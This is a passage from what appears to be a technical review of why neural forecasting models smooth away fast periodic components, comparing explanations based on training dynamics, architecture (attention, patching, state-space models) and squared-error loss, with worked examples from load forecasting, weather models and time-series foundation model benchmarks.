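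With 16-hour patches, the ripple shifts by a third of a cycle from one patch to the next, and the swing by two thirds. If the attention weights depend only on the distance between tokens arranged in a ring, attention weakens both waves by the same factor. How much attention weakens a wave therefore depends on how its period compares with the patch length, not only on its frequency.

In iTransformer, each token is a whole series, and attention averages across variables, such as the loads at different substations. Attention does not mix the time steps within a series, so it is not a low-pass filter in time. The averaging can still weaken a wave that reaches different substations at different times.

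Researchers nevertheless often explain iTransformer's failures in this way. In *Filter Then Attend*, Dayag, Tran and Xin (2026) trained the model on a signal made of a slow, a medium and a fast wave, much like the test in *FilterNet*. Adding a learned frequency filter before the attention layers reduced the MSE from 0.10 to 0.00026. Because the filter mainly amplified medium and high frequencies, they concluded that it had counteracted attention's smoothing effect.

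The improvement is large, but the explanation is doubtful. If the signal is a single series, the model receives only one token. Softmax assigns that token a weight of 1, so there is nothing to average. The filter also works on the embedded series, a list of learned features in no particular order. A high frequency in that list is a rapid change from one feature to the next, which has no fixed relation to rapid change in time.

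### Dualformer and FAiT

Two forecasters from 2026 start from the claim that attention is a low-pass filter, and they provide different amounts of evidence for it.

Dualformer sends the highest frequencies to the first layer and progressively lower ones to later layers, so that fast variation passes through less of the network. Bai and Kawahara cite the earlier theory for the low-pass effect and do not measure it. They explain the effect by arguing that slow patterns carry more energy and so dominate the attention scores, which applies the energy explanation to the architecture.

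Their test compares forecast errors on Traffic and Weather under different ways of assigning frequencies to layers. The layered scheme had a lower MSE than giving every layer the full spectrum, only low frequencies, only high frequencies or a random selection, though its advantage over the full spectrum was slight on Traffic. These results support the scheme, but they do not show that the ordinary arrangement had lost fast variation.

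He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *FAiT*, measured the spectrum more directly. They divided the energy of a model's output by the energy of the true series:

η = Σ|output X(k)|² / Σ|true X(k)|².

On electricity, traffic and weather data, the output of ordinary self-attention fell short of the true spectrum at medium and high frequencies. This is useful evidence that the outputs are too smooth, but η ignores phase. A load forecast that is one hour late scores 100%, even though its relative error on the ripple is 173%. If the sum covers the whole spectrum except the average, a forecast that omits the ripple still scores 99%. Because η compares only the final output with the truth, it also cannot separate the effect of attention from that of the data or the loss.

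He and colleagues' own results give reason for caution about this explanation, because FilterNet, which has no attention, also left a clear gap in the spectrum. So did FreTS, whose response declined towards high frequencies.

They also measured the similarity of representations within each layer. In PatchTST, iTransformer and the original Transformer, it rose steadily with depth, as the over-smoothing theory predicts. For iTransformer, though, this means the representations of different variables became more alike, which is compatible with any amount of fast variation in time.

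FAiT addresses this by adding a second branch to each attention layer. If A is the matrix of attention weights and V contains the values, the ordinary output is AV. The new branch computes the part that averaging removes, V − AV, and learned gates control how much of each to use. Removing this branch raised the average MSE over six datasets by about 2.5%, from 0.325 to 0.333.

In another version of the experiment, He and colleagues replaced V − AV with V itself, which still contains all the fast variation. The average MSE was again 0.333, the same as without the branch. If the model had suffered from a lack of fast content, V should have helped about as much as V − AV. He and colleagues take this to mean that the added content must complement the attention output. The result also suggests that the benefit comes from the way the layer combines its inputs, since the missing information was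 available in both versions.

Adding the branch to other models reduced average MSE by 9.5% for the original Transformer, 4.7% for PatchTST and 3.0% for iTransformer. iTransformer's attention does not average over time, so its gain cannot come from undoing such averaging.

### Patch size in foundation models

The study of time series foundation models by Yu and colleagues, at Amazon and Cornell, provides better evidence that architecture matters. They compared two Chronos-Bolt models, and the one with 16-step patches failed on a fast wave that the one with one-step patches forecast much better. The study also found that the choice of training loss matters, but both models belong to a family that trains with a quantile loss, so the loss is unlikely to explain the difference.

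This result counts against the averaging argument. With one-step patches, attention averages individual time steps, as in the four-token example. With 16-step patches, it does not average the steps within a patch. If averaging were the main problem, the one-step version should have done worse.

Yu and colleagues looked for the cause at an earlier stage, where a small ReLU network turns each patch into a vector. They proved that when all the patches come from one narrow band of frequencies, their vectors occupy only a few dimensions, and the number is roughly proportional to the band's width. Vectors for patches from many separate bands spread over about as many dimensions as there are bands. Slow and fast patches therefore end up in nearly perpendicular parts of the model's internal space.

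The reason is that the Fourier transform rotates the patch's coordinates, so patches with no frequencies in common are perpendicular before they enter the network. A wide network with random weights largely preserves this. The second part of the theorem assumes such weights and an offset that centres the output, so it describes a model before training. In a simulation with 64-step patches, the vectors of patches from a single frequency band had only a few significant dimensions, however many patches there were. For patches from separate bands, the weakest dimension was more than half as strong as the strongest.

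When patches are longer than one step, the later layers can respond strongly to patches that vary slowly and almost ignore those that vary quickly. A one-step patch is a single number and has no frequency, so this separation cannot arise.

Yu and colleagues found this in the trained 16-step model. They gave it a slow wave, sin(8t), and a fast one, sin(117t), one at a time, and recorded the attention scores in the first layer. The scores were far larger for the slow wave. When the input contained both waves, the scores mainly followed the slow one, so the slow wave largely determined which parts of the history the model combined.

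This harms the fast wave only if the slow cycle doesn't contain a whole number of fast cycles. Points that match in the slow cycle then fall at different places in the fast one, and combining them blurs the fast wave. Yu and colleagues checked this by changing the fast wave to sin(128t). Because 128 is a multiple of 8, every slow cycle then contains the same fast pattern. The forecast became much better, even though the new wave is slightly faster.

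A rule that faster waves are harder cannot explain this improvement. The missing 3-hour ripple is a harmonic of the daily cycle, so it belongs to the favourable kind. This mechanism should do the most damage to rhythms that do not fit into the dominant season.

The separation can even be useful. When Yu and colleagues joined slow and fast stretches end to end, the fast pattern leaked into the one-step model's forecast of the slow part. The 16-step model separated the two patterns better.

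The theorem treats slow and fast bands alike, so it cannot explain why models favour the slow patches. Yu and colleagues suggest, without proof, that the matrices that compute queries, keys and values come to align with the slow patches because the main structure in many series is slow and the fast content looks irregular or noisy. They note that a full explanation would need an analysis of how Transformers train. On this account, patching lets a model favour one band, and the training data determine which one. A 16-step model pretrained on series with strong, regular fast waves might well have the opposite bias.

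### State-space models

State-space models are another alternative to attention. They read a series one step at a time and keep a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the past. At each step, the model multiplies the state by a matrix A and adds the new input multiplied by B. The output is the state multiplied by C. Such a layer is a linear filter, and *Aligning Inductive Bias for Data-Efficient Generalization in State Space Models* (2025) gives its response at frequency ω as

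H(ω) = C (I − A·e^(−iω))⁻¹ B.

*Tuning Frequency Bias of State Space Models* (Yu et al., 2024) defines a model as biased towards low frequencies if H varies more there than at high frequencies. With a single state, A = 0.9 and B = C = 1, for instance, the gain falls from 10 to 2.6 over the lowest eighth of the frequency range, but only from 0.54 to 0.53 over the highest eighth. This layer therefore scales neighbouring fast waves almost equally, even though it can scale two slow waves very differently.

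A layer with a flat response at high frequencies has little ability to distinguish one fast rhythm from another, even if it removes none of the fast content.

The bias is present before training begins. With S4D, a common way of choosing the starting values, the part of the response that varies most is likely to lie in a narrow region of low frequencies. The 2024 study found that training also contributes to the bias, and proposed adjusting it by rescaling the starting values or by filtering the response to give more or less weight to high frequencies. The starting values are therefore a clear source of the bias in these models, and attention has no part in it.

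### Forecasters without attention

DLinear has no attention, patches or hidden state, yet it also had its largest error in the high band in the comparison of ten forecasters. Its architecture cannot be the reason, because its weights can take any value, unlike softmax weights, which must be positive and add up to one. DLinear can therefore amplify or weaken any frequency in the window and represent the daily copying rule exactly.

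If DLinear misses a regular fast component, the cause must be its training, data or loss, all of which also affect Transformers. Attention is therefore not necessary for the bias, and the evidence from trained models does not show that attention is enough to cause it. Architecture can still change the size of the bias, as the two versions of Chronos-Bolt show, but the claim that Transformers discard fast variation regardless of training is too strong.

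## Fourth explanation: a smooth forecast minimises squared error

When the future is uncertain, a smooth forecast tends to have the lowest expected squared error. A forecaster would therefore often produce forecasts with weak fast components even if it had none of the faults described so far, where training ended too early, the fast components had too little energy, or the architecture weakened them.

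### The conditional mean

The theorem of Bai and colleagues, which splits a forecast's error into an unavoidable part and an avoidable one, takes a simple form for a single future hour. If Y is the load in that hour and f is the forecast,

E(Y − f)² = Var(Y) + (E[Y] − f)².

The second term is the avoidable part of the error, and it is zero only when f equals the conditional mean E[Y], the average over all the futures compatible with the past. The squared error over a horizon is a sum over hours, so this holds for each hour separately.

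The conditional mean can be a value that never occurs. *Lossless Compression* (Wan, Tian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a series whose next value is either μ − a or μ + a, with equal probability. The forecast that minimises mean squared error is μ, with an error of a². A model that predicts a narrow distribution centred on μ gets the same score as one that assigns equal probability to the two real possibilities, because squared error evaluates only the mean of the predicted distribution.

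The same applies to a spike of uncertain timing. Suppose a spike of height 10 will occur in one of the next five hours, each equally likely.

| Forecast | Squared error | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in every hour | 8² + 4 × 2² | 80 |
| Nothing | 10² | 100 |
| 10 in one chosen hour | 0 if right (1 in 5), 10² + 10² if wrong (4 in 5) | 160 |

The flat forecast has the lowest expected error, although it looks nothing like a spike, and the only forecast with a realistic shape has the highest. Even a forecast limited to a single hour should be lower than the full height, because a spike of height h in one hour has an expected error of 100 − 4h + h², which is lowest at h = 2.

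The flat forecast also smooths the spike by weakening its high frequencies more than its low ones. In a 96-hour window, the real spike has the same amplitude at every frequency. The forecast, a five-hour block of height 2, keeps 93% of that amplitude at the 24-hour period but only 20% at the 3-hour period.

Switching to absolute error does not solve the problem, because the best forecast is then the median instead of the mean. Each hour has an 80% chance of no spike, so the median forecast is zero for every hour. This forecast has an expected total error of 10, compared with 16 for either of the alternatives in the table.

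### Uncertain timing acts as a low-pass filter

The same averaging weakens waves. Suppose machinery on the small grid produces the 3-hour ripple, and its operators restart it every night at a slightly different time. The forecaster knows the size and period of the ripple, but the wave arrives s hours later or earlier than usual. If s has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ, the average of all the possible waves is

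E[A cos(ω(t − s))] = A · exp(−ω²τ²/2) · cos(ωt),

where A is the amplitude and ω is 2π divided by the period. The best forecast is a wave with the usual timing and a reduced amplitude. The share of the amplitude that it keeps depends on the period:

| Period | τ = 30 minutes | τ = 1 hour | τ = 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 99% | 97% | 87% |
| 12 hours | 97% | 87% | 58% |
| 6 hours | 87% | 58% | 11% |
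| 3 hours | 58% | 11% | 0.02% |

Doubling the timing uncertainty has the same effect as halving the period. An uncertainty of one hour is small relative to a daily cycle, but it is a third of a 3-hour cycle, so the possible 3-hour ripples largely cancel when averaged.

With one hour of uncertainty in its timing, the best forecast of the 2 MW ripple has an amplitude of only 0.22 MW. Its expected squared error is 1.98 MW², barely below the 2.00 MW² from leaving the ripple out. Forecasting a full-strength ripple at the usual time would give an error of 3.55 MW².

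Even the best possible forecaster would therefore look spectrally biased. If the daily swing had the same one-hour timing uncertainty as the ripple, its root-mean-square relative error would be 26% on the swing and 99% on the ripple. An analyst who saw only these two figures could easily attribute the difference to the network by mistake.

The effect usually grows with the horizon, because timing is harder to predict further ahead. Suppose the timing drifts at random, so that after a day it is uncertain by one hour. The best forecast then keeps 58% of the ripple's amplitude after 6 hours and 11% after 24 hours, but it keeps 97% of the daily swing's amplitude after 24 hours.

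### The double penalty in weather forecasting

Meteorologists knew this problem before they used neural networks, and call it the double penalty. A forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place has one error where the storm occurs and another where the forecast put it. A forecast with no storm has only the first error. In the spike example, the two penalties are the two 10² terms in the squared error for a wrong guess.

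The double penalty used to be a nuisance in comparing forecasts. It became more serious when developers started to train models on squared error, because the models then learned to avoid it by smoothing. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, work out how much smoothing is best. Let the true value have variance 1, and let the forecast have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the truth. The expected squared error is

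σ² + 1 − 2σρ = (σ − ρ)² + 1 − ρ².

For a given correlation, the error is lowest when σ = ρ. A forecast that correlates 0.5 with the truth should vary half as much as the truth does. At full strength its error would be 2(1 − ρ), which is 1 when ρ = 0.5, no better than forecasting the average every time. Below that correlation, a full-strength forecast is worse than none. (The timing formula is a special case, since the exponential factor is the correlation between the usual wave and the true one.)

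Parseval's theorem lets us do the same calculation separately at each frequency. In global weather models these are spatial frequencies, which measure how quickly temperature or wind changes from place to place. A wavenumber of 100 means roughly 100 waves around the globe, each about 400 km long. Small features are harder to predict than large ones, particularly several days ahead, so the forecast with the lowest expected squared error weakens them most.

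Subich and colleagues checked this in GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, which forecasts six hours ahead and repeats the step to go further. They followed a coarse version during training, looking at the temperature about 1.5 km above sea level at wavenumber 100, a scale of 400 km. After a brief adjustment, the ratio of forecast to true amplitude closely tracked the correlation between forecast and truth at that scale. The model smoothed these features early in training, then partly restored them as it learned to predict them.

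Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, ran ten AI weather models from 30 starting dates and found the same kind of smoothing across architectures. Every model trained on squared error lost energy at fine scales, and lost more as the unpredictable share of the variance grew. This is evidence against architecture as the main cause of smoothing in weather models. It is weaker evidence against unequal energy, because fine scales have little energy in the atmosphere whatever model is used.

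### A loss that separates strength from position

A cleaner test is to change the loss and leave the architecture and the data alone. Subich and colleagues did this with what they call a modified spherical harmonic loss. At each spatial frequency, let a be the amplitude of the forecast, b the true amplitude and c the correlation between the two. The ordinary squared error is the sum over all frequencies of

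(a − b)² + 2ab(1 − c).

The first part measures the error in strength and the second the error in position. But the second part also contains a, so a model can reduce it by weakening the forecast. Subich and colleagues replaced ab with the larger of a² and b². For a true amplitude of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, the two losses are:

| Forecast amplitude | Ordinary loss | Modified loss |
|---|---|---|
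| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.50 |

The ordinary loss favours half strength, while the modified loss favours full strength. Both are zero only for a perfect forecast, and the modified loss has no settings to tune.

They then briefly fine-tuned a trained GraphCast with the new loss, which took about 26 days of computing on a single graphics processor, compared with about a year to train a comparable model from scratch. The original model's five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of the true energy at wavelengths of about 1,250 km, and more at shorter ones. After fine-tuning, the forecasts were realistic down to about 160 km.

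Subich and colleagues call both figures the effective resolution, but they used a different criterion for each. The retrained model never lost energy as steadily as the original, so they placed its limit where long forecasts began to contain more energy than the real atmosphere. The improvement is still large, and it came from the change in loss function. When they repeated the extra training with ordinary squared error, the forecasts stayed too smooth. Training with absolute error sharpened them moderately, at wavelengths from about 1,250 to 250 km.

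The effect on accuracy was smaller. Subich and colleagues grouped nine forecasts that started 12 hours apart but applied to the same moment, and scored each group with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). This score rewards a group of forecasts for being close to the truth and for having a realistic spread, and lower values are better. At five days the scores were:

| Version of GraphCast | Height of the 500 hPa pressure level | Humidity at 700 hPa | Wind at 850 hPa |
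|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.3 | 0.523 | 1.340 |
| Extra training, squared error | 82.1 | 0.526 | 1.335 |
| Extra training, absolute error | 80.6 | 0.499 | 1.313 |
| Extra training, modified loss | 80.5 | 0.510 | 1.341 |

On the pressure level, a standard measure of large-scale weather, the modified loss improved the score by 4.6%. Extra training with ordinary squared error improved it by 2.6%, so more than half of the gain came from the extra training alone. Training with absolute error did about as well on the pressure level and better on humidity and wind, although its forecasts were still too smooth. The error of the group average changed little.

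Sharpness mattered more for storms, where it improved forecasts of intensity but not position. Both the original model and the retrained one predicted Hurricane Ian's position five days ahead to within about 125 km, but the original made the storm far too weak. Over three months of tropical cyclones in 2022, the two models had equivalent position errors. The original underestimated intensity more as the forecasts got longer, whereas the retrained model's intensities were about as accurate as those in the weather analyses that both models started from. Retraining made rainfall forecasts worse at short range, probably because rain is local and never negative, which makes it a poor fit for a loss that breaks fields into waves.

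These scores do not give the squared error of single forecasts, where the theory predicts a cost. The extra error from forecasting at full strength is

2(1 − ρ) − (1 − ρ²) = (1 − ρ)²

for each unit of true variance. It is large for an unpredictable component, but small in total if such components have little energy. Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025), in *FastNet*, report results that fit. They applied the modified loss to a coarser weather model from the UK Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute. The forecasts kept their energy over a much wider range of scales, and their root mean squared error was only a few per cent higher than after training on squared error.

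The modified loss also gave extra weight to fine scales, because the strong large-scale components would otherwise have dominated it, so the experiment changed two things at once. Combining the modified loss with a penalty on errors in the slope of each weather field almost eliminated the increase in squared error.

The modified loss did not correct one fault, an excess of energy in FastNet's forecasts at wavelengths of about 400 km. This is roughly twice the spacing of the mesh on which the network does its calculations, which makes it close to the shortest wavelength the mesh can represent. Dunstan and colleagues attribute the excess to the architecture.

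### Regression to the mean in foundation models

Time series foundation models allow a comparison between losses, though a less controlled one. Yu and colleagues compared three such models. TimesFM, from Google, trains on squared error, so it should forecast the mean. Chronos-Bolt trains on a quantile loss, which is a form of absolute error, so its central forecast should be the median.

The original Chronos sorts values into a large number of bins and predicts the next bin much as a language model predicts the next word. Its cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the bin that occurred. On average, this loss is lowest when the model assigns every bin its true probability, so when two values are likely, the loss does not favour a forecast between them.

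In one test, TimesFM, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos received a series that alternated between five steps at 0 and five steps at 1. All three continued it in much the same way. Yu and colleagues then gradually scrambled the series until each value was equally likely to be 0 or 1. As the uncertainty rose, the forecasts from TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt moved towards the middle of the range, while Chronos kept forecasting values of 0 or 1. It gave almost no probability to any other bin, even those right next to 0 and 1.

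If a value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, every forecast between them has the same expected absolute error. Chronos-Bolt nonetheless tended to forecast values near the middle. Yu and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model is trained on finite samples, some of which contain more 0s and others more 1s, so a central value is the safest choice.

Whether a model should forecast one specific outcome or an average depends on the series. When Yu and colleagues added rare random spikes to a sine wave, Chronos sometimes forecast spikes, while Chronos-Bolt generally left them out. Leaving them out is better under squared error, for the same reason that a flat forecast of 2 beats a guess in the spike example.

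### Chronos and Chronos-Bolt on chaotic series

Smooth forecasts should have an advantage on chaotic systems, because small uncertainties about the present grow until the future is unpredictable. *Context parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025) tested foundation models on 135 chaotic systems. Each model received 512 past values and forecast the next 300. The paper measured time in Lyapunov times, with 30 values in each. A Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. The paper scaled every series to a variance of 1, so always forecasting the mean would give a mean squared error of about 1.

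They also included a simple copying rule, which they call context parroting. It finds the stretch of history most similar to the latest values and repeats whatever came after it.

| Forecaster | Training loss | Time before the forecast fails (Lyapunov times) | MSE at one Lyapunov time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying rule | None | 2.15 | 0.164 |
| Chronos | Cross-entropy | 1.68 | 0.268 |
| TimesFM | Squared error | 1.07 | 0.394 |
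| Time-MoE | Squared error | 0.92 | 0.315 |
| Chronos-Bolt | Quantile | 0.79 | 0.473 |

Chronos forecast accurately for about twice as long as Chronos-Bolt. In sample forecasts of the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, the models other than Chronos made the oscillations too small, often settling quickly near the mean. Chronos often succeeded by copying from its history, much like the simple rule. But *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* (2024), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, describes Chronos's performance on the Lorenz system as impressive but fragile.

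Zhang and Gilpin link the smooth forecasts to the regression losses. These losses explain why an uncertain model predicts the mean, but they don't justify doing so this early. No forecast can have a lower expected squared error than the true conditional mean. Given the same history, Chronos-Bolt had a higher squared error than Chronos and a higher absolute error (0.49 against 0.30), so the future was more predictable than Chronos-Bolt's forecasts implied. A model trained on such a loss averages over the futures it has not learned to distinguish, which can include many that are inconsistent with the history.

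The comparison also does not isolate the loss. Chronos and Chronos-Bolt use the same type of Transformer and similar training data but differ in patch size and in how they represent values. Patches cannot be the whole reason, because Time-MoE processes one step at a time and has the same tendency. Binning may matter more. Yu and colleagues found that it makes Chronos concentrate its attention on the most relevant part of the history, which helps it copy.

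On heart recordings, the ranking reversed. Over 50 steps, Chronos had a mean squared error of 1.46 and Chronos-Bolt 0.95, although both figures varied widely. The double penalty would produce this result if Chronos forecast full-sized heartbeats at the wrong moments.

### Sampled futures and their average

A probabilistic forecaster can provide both realistic forecasts and a forecast with low squared error. It can generate many possible futures, each sharp, and average them when users need a single best estimate.

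In the spike example, every sampled future would contain one spike of height 10, in an hour drawn at random. A single sample has an expected squared error of 160, the same as guessing the hour. The average of m independent samples has an expected error of 80 + 80/m, which is 88 for ten samples and approaches 80 as m grows. The average is flat, so it loses information that the samples contain, such as the fact that the load will reach 10 at some point, and a grid operator planning for the peak therefore needs the samples.

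*GenCast* (2023), a weather model from Google DeepMind, turns random noise into a possible sequence of weather states, and different noise gives a different sequence. Models trained on squared error tend instead to forecast the mean of the probable sequences, which gets blurrier at longer range.

GenCast is also trained with squared error, as Subich and colleagues point out. It is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from corrupted weather states in a series of steps. Each step estimates an average, but the partly cleaned state already makes some futures more likely than others, so the average covers a narrower range each time. Squared error leads to a smooth final forecast only when the model has to produce a single answer from the past in one step.

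*Huge Ensembles Part I* (2024) compared the spectra of 58 forecasts from neural weather models with the spectrum of their average. Each forecast's spectrum stayed the same as the forecast went on. The average lost energy, with a decline at wavelengths around 1,000 km after three to five days, much like the average of a leading physics-based ensemble. The individual spectra were constant but not necessarily correct, and Subich and colleagues describe the individual forecasts as still too smooth.

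A single trained model may also smooth forecasts differently from a true average, so a smooth forecast is not necessarily a good estimate of the conditional mean. The same study cites a comparison in which forecasts from Pangu-Weather, another neural model, were blurred but did not reproduce the spectrum of the physics-based average.

Quantile forecasts, such as those of Chronos-Bolt, only partly solve the problem, because they give a separate range for each hour. For the spike, the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile would be 0 to 10 in all five hours, which doesn't show that only one of them will have a spike.

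### Fully predictable components

This explanation does not apply to the original 3-hour ripple. Its timing is certain, so τ is zero and the best forecast keeps its full amplitude. The mean, the median and the most likely future are all the same ripple.

Another of Zhang and Gilpin's tests comes close to this case. It used 23 coupled oscillators whose behaviour was so regular that the copying rule had a mean squared error of 0.001 over 50 steps, while Chronos-Bolt had an error of 1.296. Uncertainty cannot explain an error that large. Regression losses in general cannot explain it either, because Time-MoE is also trained with one and had an error of only 0.008.

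*The Procrustean Bed of Time Series* (2025), by contrast, attributes even failures on predictable series to the loss. In its main example, a Transformer trained on squared error did worse, relative to the best linear forecast, on a pure mixture of sine waves than on a noisy copy. Its forecasts were also closer to the clean signal with the noisy copy. The paper argues that losses like squared error score each future value separately, without accounting for how the values depend on one another. By its measure, the resulting bias grows as a series becomes more predictable.

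The experiment is a useful warning, but the argument does not show that the loss is at fault. The measure compares the joint distribution of a series with the distributions of its separate values, without accounting for the observed past, which a forecaster has. For a pure sine wave, that past determines every future value, so only the exact continuation has zero squared error. The correct forecast therefore minimises the loss, but the Transformer's training failed to reach it.

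Squared error may still affect how such a failure looks. If a network has not yet learned where the peaks of the ripple fall, its ripple correlates poorly with the true one, and a weak ripple gives the lowest error. Training therefore reduces the amplitude first and restores it only as the timing improves, as happened with GraphCast's 400 km features. If training stops before the amplitude recovers, or if the architecture prevents the network from learning the timing, the forecast will be smooth even though the ripple was predictable.

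## Tests that separate the four explanations

Any of the four causes can make the 3-hour ripple in a load forecast too weak, and the resulting forecasts look much the same. To tell the causes apart, a researcher can change one factor and hold the rest fixed, which should have a different effect depending on the cause.

| Change | Networks learn smooth functions first | Networks learn strong components first | Attention or patching weakens fast waves | Squared error favours smooth forecasts |
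|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fast wave becomes the strongest | Slow wave still first if the input is time; no fixed order if it is past values | Order reverses | Fast wave still too weak | Forecast keeps the same share of its amplitude |
| Much longer training | Fast wave appears | Fast wave appears | Fast wave stays weak | Fast wave stays weak on new data |
| Shorter patches or no attention | Little change | Little change | Fast wave changes in strength | No change |
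| A different loss | Little change | Helps if it gives weak components more weight | Little change | Fast wave regains its strength, but not its timing |
| The fast wave becomes fully predictable | Still late | Still late | Still weak | Forecast contains it in full |

Longer training should fix slow learning whether smoothness or strength determines the order in which a model learns frequency components, so only changing the components' energies can show which one does. The architecture column is based on the argument that attention averages out fast variation. Yu and colleagues suggest instead that patches let a model favour one frequency band, and if so, the training data could make it favour the fast one.

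### Signals with a perfect forecast

On real data the last row is the hardest to test, because nobody knows how predictable each component is. A noise-free periodic signal removes that doubt. A sine wave that completes f cycles per time step obeys

x(t+1) = 2cos(2πf) · x(t) − x(t−1),

so two past values give the next one, however slow or fast the wave is. A sum of m sine waves obeys a similar rule with 2m past values. A 96-step window is therefore long enough for 48 waves, even if some of them take several windows to complete a cycle.

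These rules are linear, and their weights depend only on the frequencies. If a model trains and tests on the same signal, the conditional mean is the exact continuation, so uncertainty cannot explain a wave missing from the forecast. Three recent benchmarks use clean signals of this kind.

### Fifteen forecasters on ten clean signals

In *SynTSBench*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained 15 forecasters on ten periodic signals of 5,000 steps each. The models received 96 past values, and nearly all trained for up to 30 epochs. The errors below are averages over horizons of 24, 48, 96 and 192 steps. Always forecasting the mean would give an error of about 1.

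| Model | Slow sine (200 steps) | Fast sine (20 steps) | Ten sines | Sawtooth | Square wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | < 0.00001 | < 0.00001 | < 0.00001 | < 0.00001 | 0.107 |
| PaiFilter (a version of FilterNet) | < 0.00001 | < 0.00001 | < 0.00001 | < 0.00001 | 0.115 |
| iTransformer | 0.0011 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.105 |
| PatchTST | 0.0135 | 0.0089 | 0.0080 | 0.0079 | 0.114 |
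| SegRNN (recurrent) | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | 0.732 | 0.086 | 0.157 |
| Autoformer | 0.645 | 0.011 | 0.772 | 0.082 | 0.292 |

Twelve of the 15 models had a larger error on the slow sine than on the fast one. This may be because the slow cycle is twice as long as the window, but DLinear's error of 4 × 10⁻¹¹ shows that the window contains enough information.

PatchTST uses patches of 16 steps here, and its error is about 0.008 on almost every signal, from a single fast sine to a mixture of ten waves or a sawtooth. If patching removed fast variation, the error should depend on how much of it the signal contains. SegRNN's error instead grows with the number of waves, from 0.0004 for one fast sine to 0.018 for three waves, 0.32 for five and 0.73 for ten. Autoformer's error changes erratically, from 0.37 on two waves to 0.03 on three and 0.64 on five. Tan and colleagues give no spread over repeated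 runs, so some of this variation may be chance.

In an earlier experiment in *FilterNet*, iTransformer had an MSE of 0.11 on a mixture of three waves, and critics blamed its architecture. In SynTSBench, its MSE on three waves is 0.0008. The two signals are not identical, but the architecture can forecast a mixture of this kind, so the earlier failure probably came from the training set-up or the particular signal.

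All 15 models did badly on the square wave. Tan and colleagues blame its sudden jumps, but the sawtooth also jumps once per cycle, and ten of the models forecast it with an error below 0.001.

A flaw in the signal could explain the difference. The benchmark computes the square wave as the sign of a sine. Where the sine crosses zero, rounding error can make the computed value slightly positive or negative, so its sign is close to arbitrary. If the period is 20 steps, as for the fast sine, one value in ten could fall on a crossing. The best forecast for an arbitrary sign is zero, which would give an overall MSE of 0.1. Nine of the models scored between 0.105 and 0.117. Tan and colleagues don't state the period, so this is a guess, but it would explain why such different models have almost the same error.

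### A predictable spike that models shrink

Another test in SynTSBench used spikes that recur every 96 steps and vary in height. Several forecasters, including PaiFilter and TimeMixer, predicted spikes that were far too small. TSMixer, an MLP, got both the timing and the height right.

Tan and colleagues trace the failure to normalisation. Many forecasters first subtract the window's mean and divide by its standard deviation, then reverse both steps at the end. Suppose spikes of 10 MW and 20 MW alternate, and each window contains exactly one. After normalisation, a window with a 10 MW spike is identical to one with a 20 MW spike in the same place. The next spike will be either twice or half as high as the last, but the normalised window contains no information about which. The forecast with the lowest squared error is 0.8 times the last spike, so the model predicts 8 MW when 20 MW is coming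 and 16 MW when 10 MW is coming.

Two causes work together in this case. The raw window determines the next spike, but the architecture discards part of that information, so the forecast that minimises squared error is an average of the possible values. Removing the normalisation layers from iTransformer greatly improved its forecasts. A linear model would still fail in the example, because no straight line maps 0 to 0, 10 to 20 and 20 to 10.

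### Foundation models on the same kind of signal

Tan and colleagues also tested three foundation models on clean periodic signals, with 512 past values and no retraining. The average MSE was 0.06 for Time-MoE, 0.53 for the Chronos-Bolt version of Chronos and 1.35 for Moirai, which is worse than forecasting the mean. Time-MoE processes one step at a time and Chronos-Bolt processes patches, so Time-MoE's lower error fits the evidence on patch size. But the models also differ in training data and loss, and on trends the order reversed, with Time-MoE by far the worst of the three.

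### One frequency band at a time

Janssen and colleagues tested the effect of frequency more directly. They generated sets of 800 hourly series, each 35,040 steps long, and confined the waves in each set to one narrow frequency band. The bands ranged from cycles of 70 hours or more to cycles of just over two hours. Four models received 96 hours of data and forecast the next 96. Each configuration ran nine times, once for each combination of three versions of the data and three random starts.

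Averaged over models and wave shapes, the MSE was about 0.575 higher in the slowest band than in the best band, where a cycle takes five to six hours. Among the faster bands, frequency made no significant difference. Each set contains only one band, so none combines a strong slow wave with a weak fast one. The experiment is therefore evidence against temporal frequency as a cause in itself, but it does not test the effect of energy.

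Wave shape affected error more than frequency did, but the direction of the effect depended on the model. In the five-to-six-hour band, switching from sine to sawtooth waves halved the error of two models, from 0.175 to 0.088 for Autoformer and from about 0.087 to 0.044 for S-Mamba, a state-space model. The error of R-Linear, a linear model, rose from 0.313 to 0.385. Sawtooth waves contain more fast variation than sine waves. The benchmark's formula also gives them two cycles in the time of one sine cycle, so they are twice as fast as their band suggests. Autoformer and S-Mamba therefore did better on signals that were both sharper and faster.

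A linear rule can continue clean sines exactly, so R-Linear's large error on them needs an explanation. Janssen and colleagues argue that the model is not expressive enough for 800 related series. But each series can be predicted from its own past, and R-Linear's 7.5 million weights are about as many as 800 separate maps from 96 values to 96 values would need.

Slow learning is a more likely cause. Two waves in the same band differ by at most 1.4 cycles over a 96-hour window, so when a series mixes several of them, they look nearly alike and the differences between them carry little energy. A linear forecaster learns its response to low-energy patterns slowly, and these models trained for only five epochs. This difficulty would be the same in every band, which fits the flat results.

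Janssen and colleagues also found that none of the four models reproduced the spectrum of a clean signal without adding false frequencies. They attribute this to local minima, settings of the weights where every small change makes the error worse even though better settings exist elsewhere. That cannot be the whole reason, because R-Linear had the same problem, and a linear model trained on squared error has no such minima.

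Adding a trend to the waves reduced the error of all four models. This does not necessarily contradict the energy explanation, in which a strong slow component should delay the learning of weaker ones. The benchmark scales every signal to a variance of 1, and a trend takes up part of that variance, so the total error can fall even if the forecasts of the waves get no better.

### New frequencies at test time

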